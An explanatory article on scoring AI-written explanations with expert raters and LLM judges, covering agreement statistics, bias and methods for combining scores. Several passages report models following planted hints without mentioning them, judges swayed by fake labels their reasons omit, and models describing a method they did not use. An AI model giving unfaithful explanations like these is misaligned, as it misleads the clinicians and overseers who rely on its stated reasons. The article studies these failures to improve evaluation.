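# Scoring machine-written explanations with experts and language models: agreement, combined scores and calibrated trust

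## Who scores what: experts, model judges and explanations

Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, answer questions for doctors, lawyers, analysts and teachers, and usually explain their answers. Until recently, human experts judged the quality of those explanations. Now a second language model often grades them, alongside the expert or instead of one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 134 studies of this practice in healthcare alone: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

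*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) includes a question in the style of the US medical licensing exam about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and one great vessel leaving the heart instead of two. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to predict what further tests will most likely show. A language model answers that they will show low parathyroid hormone, because the baby probably has DiGeorge syndrome (a missing piece of chromosome 22). It gives three sentences of reasons, citing the malformed face and palate, the abnormal heart and the mother's substance use. In a hypothetical scoring, a physician rates these reasons 4 out of 5, and a second model, using the same text and scale, rates them 5.

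If two raters give a model's explanation of a diagnosis a 4 and a 5, the scores might mean that the diagnosis is right, or only that the reasons are medically sound, that they read well, or that they are what led the model to its answer. These are separate claims, and close scores don't show which one the raters had in mind or whether the raters were right.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model used to score or compare texts against stated criteria. A person writes the criteria (the rubric), puts them into a prompt with the text to grade, and chooses the scale. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, names helpfulness, accuracy and clarity as the criteria, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. Often the setup involves little more than a prompt like this.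 Many researchers also include worked examples in the prompt. Some give the judge clinical guidelines to consult or train it on expert ratings, but Li and colleagues found each of these practices in fewer than one study in ten.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, built a judge for machine-written summaries of hospital records. Their rubric has nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and synthesis, all but one graded from 1 to 5. The judge receives the patient's notes, the summary and the rubric, as the physician raters did, and returns a grade for each attribute with a sentence or two of reasons. For one summary, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded synthesis 5, with a favourable comment on how the text grouped medical themes into an overall picture. OpenAI's o3-mini graded it 2, with the explanation that the summary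 grouped its statements loosely and never put the acute problem first for the emergency physician who would read it. The human raters' median score was 2.

GPT-4o's justification sounds reasonable on its own, but it is also an explanation, open to the same doubts as the explanations a judge grades. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels such as "expert" or "new" to otherwise unchanged texts. The labels shifted the judges' verdicts, but the judges' written reasons rarely mentioned them. A judge's written reasons therefore don't verify its verdict, and the reader has to check them too.

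Grading one text at a time, as Croxford and colleagues did, is called pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes comparison as central to collecting preferences for training models, whereas grading and educational feedback need a score that means something by itself. Comparison is easier in one respect, because the judge doesn't have to remember what separates a 3 from a 4. In one legal study described in the review *SoK* (2026), comparisons also recovered the quality ranking far better than rubric scores did. But comparisons give only a ranking, so the better of two wrong explanations still wins. The number of pairs also grows quickly (ten texts make 45), and a judge may favour whichever text comes first, so careful researchers run each pair in both orders.

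A jury combines the scores of several model judges by averaging or voting. The hope is that the models' quirks will cancel out, which requires the quirks to differ. Letting judges discuss their scores is a separate design that can fail in a different way. In another example from Croxford and colleagues, two copies of o3-mini in discussion both gave a summary 5 for organisation, and a coordinating copy adopted the 5 because they agreed. The same model working alone had flagged a mistimed statement and given 3, which was also the human median. This is only one anecdote, but agreement between copies of one model decided the score.

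### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is any text that gives reasons for an answer or a score. What a reader can learn from it depends a good deal on who wrote it and when.

Many current models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they restate the problem, try approaches, check results and drop some of the approaches. Because the trace can shape the answer, it is the best candidate for a record of how the model reached it. However, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before producing much of the trace, so the trace may not be an accurate record.

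Users of the leading commercial models mostly don't see the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw text. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest models hide even the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's interface doesn't return its models' reasoning text either. A physician who opens a panel labelled "thinking" may therefore be reading one model's summary of another model's reasoning. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but outside readers can't confirm this.

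A justification written after the answer is less closely tied to the process that produced it, because the answer is already fixed and the model only has to make it look well founded. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) tests for this by prompting a judge to compare a model's trace with its later self-explanation when both give the same answer. The judge decides whether the model guessed in the trace and then presented the guess as a careful derivation.

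The remaining kind is a plain-language account of another system's output, as when a language model tells a nurse why a hospital's risk calculator flagged a patient. The language model played no part in the decision and has only the information it was given. There is little research on scoring such accounts. The closest study is *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), in which people and model judges rated explanations of a separate system's predictions. Some of these explanations came from LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs most influenced a prediction.

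### Correct, plausible, faithful

The answer about the newborn is correct because DiGeorge syndrome commonly leaves the parathyroid glands underdeveloped. The reasons are plausible and mostly correct, although the mother's drinking does not cause the missing piece of chromosome, and a strict physician might take a point off for that. *LExT* (2025), a framework for scoring explanations, defines plausibility as how reasonable and robust an explanation appears to a human, and counts correctness, meaning closeness to an expert's explanation, as one part of it. Scoring plausibility and correctness separately is safer, because an explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong.

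An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, Bolla and colleagues deleted each cited concept from the question and asked GPT-4o-mini again. Its answer changed when they removed the abnormal vessel. Two of the five cited concepts made no difference, as the model still answered low parathyroid hormone without the malformed jaw and palate or without the mother's substance use. A physician would probably find the first of these among the most convincing.

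That result needs careful interpretation. The palate and the heart both point to the same syndrome, so a model could use both and still give the same answer if either were deleted. The model also changed its answer once when the researchers merely reworded this question three times, so a changed answer after a deletion may be noise. Bolla and colleagues call the evidence behavioural, meaning that it concerns the model's outputs, not its internal computation.

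*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums like 36 + 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, along the lines of "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described is valid, so a teacher would accept the explanation, even though it leaves out part of what the model did.

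An explanation can also have one of these properties without another in other ways. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, planted hints pointing to wrong answers in medical questions. The three models usually followed the hints, but two almost never mentioned them in their explanations. A model could also reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, in which case its explanation would be faithful but wrong.

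Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The stated steps must matter to the conclusion, so that negating one would change the answer. The conclusion must really depend on the steps. The account must include every critical cause, though not every internal operation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. This last condition fits awkwardly, because they grant that a model can reason incorrectly, so soundness is not strictly required, yet they list it among the jointly necessary conditions. It seems better to count soundness under correctness and keep faithfulness for the question of what caused the answer.

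A rater who sees only the text can judge whether an explanation is plausible and, with enough knowledge of the subject, whether it is correct. The rater usually can't judge whether it is faithful, unless the explanation contradicts itself, for instance by computing a triangle's longest side as 16 and then continuing with the right value, 13. The physician's 4 and the judge's 5 therefore measure plausibility and correctness at best. That may be enough for a decision about one baby, since a correct answer is useful however it was produced. It isn't enough when a doctor uses the reasons to catch errors, because checking reasons that played no part in an answer is a poor way to check the answer.

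### Trust and reliance

Suppose a second doctor reads the diagnosis and both scores and has to decide what to do next. Trust is this doctor's attitude towards the model, while reliance is an act, such as treating the baby based on the model's output. The distinction goes back to Lee and See, who studied industrial automation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) applies it to people looking for health information, describing trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as specific to each case. It cites experiments in which harder and more uncertain tasks changed how much people relied on a system but not how much they trusted it. However, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, which combines attitude and act, so it helps to check whether a study used a questionnaire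 or observed what people did.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the real chance that the output is correct. Matching the model's average accuracy isn't enough. If a model is right 80 times in 100, a doctor who feels 80% sure of every answer is correct on average but can't tell which 20 answers to reject. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) therefore requires that people recognise when a system is reliable and when it isn't, and adapt. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from the older literature on automation, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A doctor who trusts a model because it writes fluently fails that condition even when the model is right.

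Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as a usually unintentional behaviour and contrasts it with underreliance, which means rejecting help that would have been good. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement, can lead to overreliance. This bias does no visible harm as long as the machine is right.

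*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that acceptance rates alone cannot show whether a doctor is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor accepts 90 of its answers, the doctor may have rejected exactly the ten wrong ones, or may have rejected ten right ones and accepted every error. Making people warier of every answer does not necessarily help either, since they may stop using the tool. The 4 and the 5 are useful to the second doctor to the extent that wrong diagnoses tend to receive lower scores. If the explanations for wrong answers are just as persuasive and score just as high, the scores will raise trust in right and wrong answers alike.

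### Who checks whom

Expert raters could supply that discrimination if there were enough of them. The physicians whose ratings Croxford and colleagues used took about ten minutes per summary, while the best model judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. At those rates, a thousand summaries would take about 167 hours of physicians' time, or six hours of computing and $50. A hospital that changes its model or prompts has new outputs to evaluate, and so has to spend that time and money again.

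Experts can rate a sample of the explanations instead of all of them. The judge rates the same sample, and researchers measure how well the two agree, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If agreement is high enough, the judge grades the rest alone. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes such a check for answers to patients' questions around surgery, in which physicians and the judge sorted the answers into the same four categories. By convention, the physicians' rating serves as the reference label, which the study treats as correct, but it can be wrong. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, recounts an audit in which a judge caught clinical errors that human reviewers had missed, such as drugs inappropriate for asthma care.

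Alternatively, the expert and the judge both score every item. Croxford and colleagues tried adding their judge to a panel of seven human raters, and also tried replacing one of the raters with it. Someone then has to decide whether to average the scores, weight them, or call in another rater when they are far apart. An expert who sees the judge's score before writing one down may move their own score towards it, which leaves the panel with fewer independent opinions than scores. Co-scoring means any use of expert ratings and judge ratings of the same kind of item together, so it includes both this arrangement and the sample check.

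The model can also assess the expert's own work. The nearest example is *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' scores with human experts' scores on the short case summaries that medical students write when they practise diagnosis. With students, a teacher's rating can overrule the model's. But when a model scores a consultant's note, the person who would normally supply the reference label is the one being assessed, so a second consultant has to supply it.

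## What agreement statistics measure, and when they mislead

The first step in checking a model judge against experts is to count how often they reach the same verdict. In an invented example, the experts and the judge each mark the same 100 explanations as pass or fail. The experts pass 70, and the judge passes 66 of those. The experts fail the other 30, and the judge passes 16 of those.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
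|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Experts fail | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The experts and the judge agree on 66 passes and 14 fails out of 100 explanations, so raw agreement is 80%. That overstates the judge's skill, since a program that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with the experts 70% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected if the two sides' verdicts were unrelated. The experts pass 70% of explanations and the judge passes 82%, so by chance both would pass an explanation 0.70 × 0.82 = 57.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.30 × 0.18 = 5.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 62.8%. The actual agreement of 80% is 17.2 points above chance, and perfect agreement would be 37.2 points above it, so kappa is 17.2 / 37.2 = 0.46.

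A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which researchers still quote, 0.46 is "moderate". The table is more informative than that label because it shows that the judge passes 94% of the explanations that the experts pass but fails only 47% of those that the experts fail.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 expert-judged comparisons between chatbot answers. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. They put chance agreement at about a third, because the experts could also call a tie. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa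 of about 0.78. Their raw figures leave out the items that experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, and this probably accounts for most of the remaining gap.

### When most explanations are good

Kappa also depends on how many of the explanations are good. In the table, the 20 disagreements stay fixed, with 16 bad explanations that the judge passes and 4 good ones that it fails, and only the number that the experts pass varies. The last column shows Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that assumes less chance agreement when one verdict is much more common.

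| Experts pass | Bad explanations the judge catches | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 of 50 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 70 | 14 of 30 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 84 | 0 of 16 | 80% | −0.07 | 0.76 |

In the bottom row the judge catches no bad explanations at all, and raw agreement is still 80%. Kappa is right to collapse here.

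But kappa can also fall when the judge is no worse. If a different judge gives the experts' verdict on 80% of the good explanations and 80% of the bad ones, its raw agreement is 80% whatever the mix. Its kappa is 0.60 if half the explanations are good, but 0.35 if 90 in 100 are. A hospital that switched to a model that writes fewer bad explanations could see its judge's kappa drop by two fifths for this reason alone.

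When nearly all ratings fall in one category, kappa can be zero even though the raters almost always agree. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one and on all 14 for the other. The formula gives the first zero when only one rater puts every item in the same category. The second zero is presumably a convention, because the formula divides zero by zero when all the scores are identical. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the general problem in 1990, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls it the kappa paradox.

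Some researchers drop kappa to avoid the paradox. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), in which human annotators agreed on 49 of 50 preferences in a deliberately lopsided set, uses raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two categories. These measures avoid the paradox, but AC1 can mislead anyone who needs warnings about bad explanations. In the invented table, AC1 rises as the judge catches fewer bad explanations and is highest when the judge catches none, while PABAK stays at 0.60. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) more cautiously reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. Printing the whole table, or at least the 94% and the 47%, seems better still, because no single coefficient separates the judge's two kinds of error.

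### Scores on a scale

Most rubrics ask for a score from 1 to 5, and plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement according to its size. With quadratic weights, a one-point difference has a penalty of 1 and a four-point difference has a penalty of 16. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Some steps on the scale may matter more than others, but the weights don't reflect this. If 3 is the pass mark, the step from 2 to 3 decides whether a doctor sees the explanation at all, yet it has the same penalty as the step from 4 to 5. Quadratic weights also penalize small differences so lightly that raters who seldom give the same score can still get a high value.

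Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it lets the researcher choose how to measure the distance between two scores. For the 100 explanations it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from everyone's pooled scores, so it treats the raters as interchangeable. An alpha for two experts and a judge therefore doesn't show whether the judge disagrees with both experts or the experts disagree with each other.

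The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the explanations, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. Its versions differ in whether they count a rater's general severity as error, and in whether they describe a single rater or the average of several. The value for the average is always higher. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators correlated with one another at 0.967, and the intraclass correlation of their average was 0.996. The difference is small because the annotators nearly always agreed. *PainterBench* (2026) gives a more typical case from ratings of drawings, in which two raters correlated at only 0.39 but the average of eight had a reliability of 0.84. A paper that reports only the reliability of the average can make raters who often disagree look consistent. All versions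 also depend on the range of quality in the sample, so the same raters look less reliable when every explanation is fairly good.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, uses only the order of the scores. Pearson's r also uses the relative distances between them, but neither measures whether one rater is harsher than another. Suppose experts give five explanations the scores 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Both correlations are 1, even though the judge scores every explanation one point lower than the experts do. Plain kappa is −0.25, quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.68, and the intraclass correlation is 0.72 if the judge's harshness counts as error and 1 if it doesn't. With a pass mark of 3, the experts pass four of the five explanations and the judge passes two.

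*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage test designed to address this problem. Three experts and 54 models scored the same 1,994 machine-written answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing each with a reference answer. In the first stage, a model's scores had to correlate with the experts' average at 0.80 or more, and 36 models passed. The second stage took each model's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' average kappa with one another, which was 0.80. Twenty-three models came within one standard deviation of the experts' average, which the paper calls human-like, and four were more than one standard deviation above it. These 27 models make up the top tier. The other nine passed the correlation stage but failed the kappa stage.

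The line between the tiers is uncertain because the standard deviation used to set it comes from only three pairs of experts. Loosening the limit from 1 to 1.96 standard deviations would include six more models. Han and colleagues call the four highest models "super-consistent" and ask whether they are more reliable than people or oversimplify the task. These models' kappas were between 0.804 and 0.813, so their agreement may not need either explanation.

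A more serious limit is that the judges were given the reference answer. The highest kappa in *Judge's Verdict*, 0.813, belonged to Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024. Norman and colleagues tested the same model on JudgeBench, where a judge must decide which of two answers is correct without a reference answer. Its kappa there was 0.271, the lowest of the 21 judges. The tasks and scales differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a judge that matches experts when it has a reference answer may do much worse without one. This matters for explanations of a new patient's diagnosis, which have no reference answer.

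### The human ceiling

Whether a kappa of 0.65 between judge and expert is good depends on how well two experts agree. Experts have different habits and make mistakes, so a judge can't match both when they disagree. Researchers therefore use agreement between experts as a benchmark, often called the human ceiling. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score machine-written literature surveys. The judge's kappa with experts was 0.65 and the experts' kappa with one another was 0.70, so the judge agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other.

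A judge can easily match the level of agreement between experts when that level is low. If two experts have a kappa of 0.3, a judge that also reaches 0.3 has matched them, but the rubric may be too vague for anyone's scores to be useful.

The comparison can also mislead if it tests the judge against the experts' average score but tests each expert against one other expert at a time. Suppose each score is the explanation's true quality plus the rater's own error. Averaging several experts' scores cancels some of their errors, so the average is closer to the true quality than a typical expert's score is. Any rater's scores will then tend to match the average better than they match a single expert's scores.

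The same assumption determines the size of the effect. If two experts correlate at r, a judge as error-prone as one of them correlates with the average of k experts at r/√(r + (1 − r)/k). With r at 0.40, the judge correlates at 0.40 with one expert, 0.48 with the average of two and 0.60 with the average of sixteen. The judge's scores are the same each time, so the rise is entirely due to the average being more reliable than a single expert. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured a similar effect with votes. Comparing models with the majority vote of three human coders, instead of with each coder, raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. Comparing the models' majority vote with individual humans raised alpha by 0.07.

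In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters scored how far chatbot replies to distressed people endorsed those people's own accounts of events. The raters' kappa with each other was 0.40, but two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the raters' average. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the judges outperformed the humans.

The warning is right, although averaging may not explain the whole difference. By the formula above, which applies only roughly to their weighted kappa, averaging two raters would raise an equally good judge's agreement from 0.40 to about 0.48. The remaining difference could be real or noise, because the 0.40 comes from 60 replies and has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64. On how much the replies soothed the person, the two raters agreed with each other at 0.80, while the same judges agreed with the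 raters' average at only 0.67 and 0.72. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a larger gap, with experts correlating at 0.158 with one another and a judge correlating at 0.715 with the mean of all sixteen experts.

A fairer comparison measures the judge and the experts against the same kind of labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between a judge and the combined labels of five experts, and compares it with the range of 0.62 to 0.88 for pairs of experts. This comparison favors the judge. The paper also reports the judge's kappa with each expert separately, which ranges from 0.66 to 0.88 and is much better evidence that the judge is comparable to an expert.

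### Leaving one expert out

Another way to make the comparison fair is to remove one expert from the panel and see whether that expert or the judge agrees more closely with the remaining experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) formalized this test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their procedure needs at least three annotators, and they suggest using 50 to 100 items.

Suppose experts A, B and C and a judge each mark 100 explanations as pass or fail. For each explanation, the researcher checks whether A's verdict or the judge's agrees with more of the other two experts, B and C. Say the judge agrees with more of them on 20 explanations, A does on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 75% of the explanations, and A does at least as well as the judge on 80%.

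At this point A is slightly ahead, with 80% to the judge's 75%. But experts are expensive, so the test subtracts an allowance for cost from A's figure. The recommended allowance for experts is 0.2, which lowers A's figure to 60%. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's 75% exceeds 60% by more than sampling noise would explain. It does in this example (p ≈ 0.014), so the judge wins against A. The researcher repeats this for B and C, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts. If the figures for B and C were the same as for A, the judge would win all three comparisons, even though each expert was closer to the others slightly more often than the judge was.

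The choice of allowance strongly affects whether a judge passes. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students and 0.1 for untrained crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves the most money. These values give a judge the most leeway when it replaces physicians or lawyers, whose mistakes often have the most serious consequences. They say researchers can consider the consequences of mistakes when choosing the value, and in medicine that would be a good reason to choose a smaller one.

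Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on two of the datasets, and most models passed on four. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge should therefore pass on each rubric criterion separately before it takes over scoring that criterion.

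Lopsided ratings are also a problem in one of their cases. Human annotators scored news summaries for consistency and gave 89% of them a 5. The small open model Mistral-v3 was the only judge whose scores were similarly lopsided, and it passed on consistency, although its correlation with the humans across the whole dataset was just 0.12. A judge can pass in such cases by giving nearly everything the top score, so Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the rarer scores more heavily.

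They also prove that a perfect judge under their test would give the panel's majority verdict for categories and the panel's mean for numerical scores. Passing the test therefore justifies using the judge in place of another annotator like those on the panel, for similar material and the same criteria, at the chosen allowance for cost. It doesn't show that the judge is right, because a judge that reproduced all the panel's errors would get a perfect score. It also doesn't justify dropping the experts altogether, since someone has to check the judge again when the material changes.

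Leaving one annotator out without the rest of the procedure proves even less. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed with one another only 56% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. In 84.1% of comparisons, a model judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the excluded person did. This result is weaker than it sounds because "at least as often" counts ties as wins, and the people hardly agreed on what was persuasive.

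### How many raters an item needs

If single experts are erratic, averaging the scores of several can help. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between two raters. When r is 0.40, the reliability is 0.57 with two raters, 0.77 with five and 0.87 with ten, so the first few additions help most. *PainterBench* solves the formula for k and finds that a reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − r)/r raters, rounded up, which is five when r is 0.40. Its final design used twelve because r was estimated from a pilot with 30 drawings and the true value could have been much lower.

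Researchers with a fixed budget must also choose between more raters and more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings of, for example, whether comments are toxic or chatbot conversations are safe. In the simulator, one model answers as the human raters do and another answers with some added distortion. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see when a significance test could distinguish the two models.

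Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, found that the best number of raters per item depended on how they compared the models with humans. When they measured how often a model matched the majority verdict, one or two raters per item usually worked best, and extra money was better spent on more items. The best number was almost always more than ten when they measured how closely a model matched the whole spread of human answers. For every dataset, at least one measure gave a significant result with 1,000 ratings or fewer. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

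Collecting many ratings per item is worthwhile when disagreement between raters is part of what the researcher wants to measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be the better use of a fixed budget. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studied how to get a stable ranking of systems and found that rating each document once was consistently better than rating half as many documents twice.

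There is also reason to be cautious about these numbers. In the toxicity simulations, the best result with 1,000 ratings came from having 120 raters score each of only about eight comments. Eight may be enough when all the simulated comments come from one simple distribution, but real comments vary in ways that eight examples can't cover. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their results on newly collected ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) later allowed for raters with consistent habits across items, and the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 in one case and from 40 to 100 in another.

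For explanations, this suggests two designs. Having experts rate many explanations a few times each is better for checking whether a judge's pass or fail usually matches the experts' majority. Finding out which explanations divide experts requires many more ratings per explanation, which few hospitals could afford for more than a small sample.

### Raters who share a mistake

Ratings are reliable if they are consistent, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are consistent, but averaging more of them won't bring the result closer to the real temperature. Similarly, adding raters helps only with errors that differ from one rater to another.

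A model judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same comparisons several times and in both orders. The small open model Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, the highest they measured, but it chose the text in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. Judges that are consistent with themselves can also disagree with each other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but with one another only 76%.

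Agreement statistics don't reveal errors that the judge and the experts both miss. Suppose that ten of the 66 explanations that both pass in the invented table contain an unnoticed error, such as the claim that a mother's drinking causes the missing piece of chromosome 22. Raw agreement is still 80% and kappa is still 0.46. If the judge improved until it matched the experts on every item, kappa would rise to 1, but all ten wrong explanations would still pass.

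The choice of raters can build such a mistake into the reference labels. Chi and colleagues had lay people and the clinically trained raters look for the same behaviour in the chatbot replies. By majority vote, the lay raters found only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. If the lay verdicts had been the reference labels, a judge would have lost marks for finding the other 12. Chi and colleagues add that model judges may share blind spots with the models that wrote the text, in which case several judges could agree for the same bad reason.

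Finding a mistake that raters share requires evidence other than their agreement. Researchers can swap the order of two texts, plant known errors in explanations to see which raters catch them, or compare an answer with what happened later. A blood test on the newborn, for example, would show whether her parathyroid hormone was low, but not whether each stated reason was sound, which often only another expert can judge.

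## How expert and model scores can be combined

A hospital that has expert and judge verdicts on the same sample of explanations can estimate the share of its model's explanations that are sound, meaning that the experts would pass them. It can also estimate the chance that a particular explanation is sound. The hospital needs the share to decide whether to keep the model, while a doctor reading an explanation needs the chance. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages from the same table, but a judge can get the share right and still be wrong about individual explanations. If it passes ten unsound explanations and fails ten sound ones, the errors cancel out in the share, but doctors would get the wrong verdict on twenty explanations.

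### The share of sound explanations in a batch

In the invented table of 100 explanations, the experts pass 70 and the judge passes 82. Suppose the judge alone then grades 1,000 more explanations from the same model and passes 80% of them.

The judge passed 80% of the new explanations, but the share that are sound is probably well below that, because in the sample the judge passed 12 percentage points more than the experts did. The judge graded so many explanations that the standard error of the 80% estimate (the typical size of the error due to sampling) is only 0.013, but this doesn't account for the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even a judge that agrees with experts on 80% of items, as this one does, can overstate or understate the share by as much as 20 points.

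Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity q1, the share of sound explanations that it passes, and its specificity q0, the share of unsound ones that it fails. Here q1 is 66/70 = 0.943 and q0 is 14/30 = 0.467. If a share θ of the explanations is sound, the judge's pass rate is

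p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

which is 0.267 / 0.410 = 0.65 for the new explanations. The same algebra shows that this judge's raw pass rate is too high for any batch in which fewer than about 90% of the explanations are sound, and too low for better batches.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's mean on the new items and subtracts the judge's average error on the expert-labelled ones, without needing sensitivity or specificity. That error is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

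Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ, which depends on how well the judge predicts the experts:

estimate = experts' mean + λ × (judge's mean on new items − judge's mean on labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert verdicts. The best λ is the covariance between expert and judge verdicts divided by the product of the variance of the judge's verdicts and 1 + n/N, where n is the number of labelled items and N the number of new ones. Here λ is about 0.49 and the estimate is 0.69.

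*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the sensitivity-specificity correction also fits this form. Its weight is 1/J, where J is the denominator q0 + q1 − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes sound and unsound explanations equally often. Here J is 0.41, so the weight is 2.44. The three methods therefore differ only in the weight they give to the fall in the judge's pass rate from 82% to 80%. This judge's pass rate moves only 0.41 points for each point of real change in the share of sound explanations, so the sensitivity-specificity correction converts the two-point fall into one of nearly five points. But a two-point fall could easily be sampling noise, which the large weight also magnifies.

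The next table shows the downside of that. Its last column is for a better judge, which passes 67 of the 70 sound explanations, fails 27 of the 30 unsound ones, and passes 70% of the new batch.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Standard error with a better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 0.65 | 0.094 | 0.032 |
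| PPI | 0.68 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| PPI++ | 0.69 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

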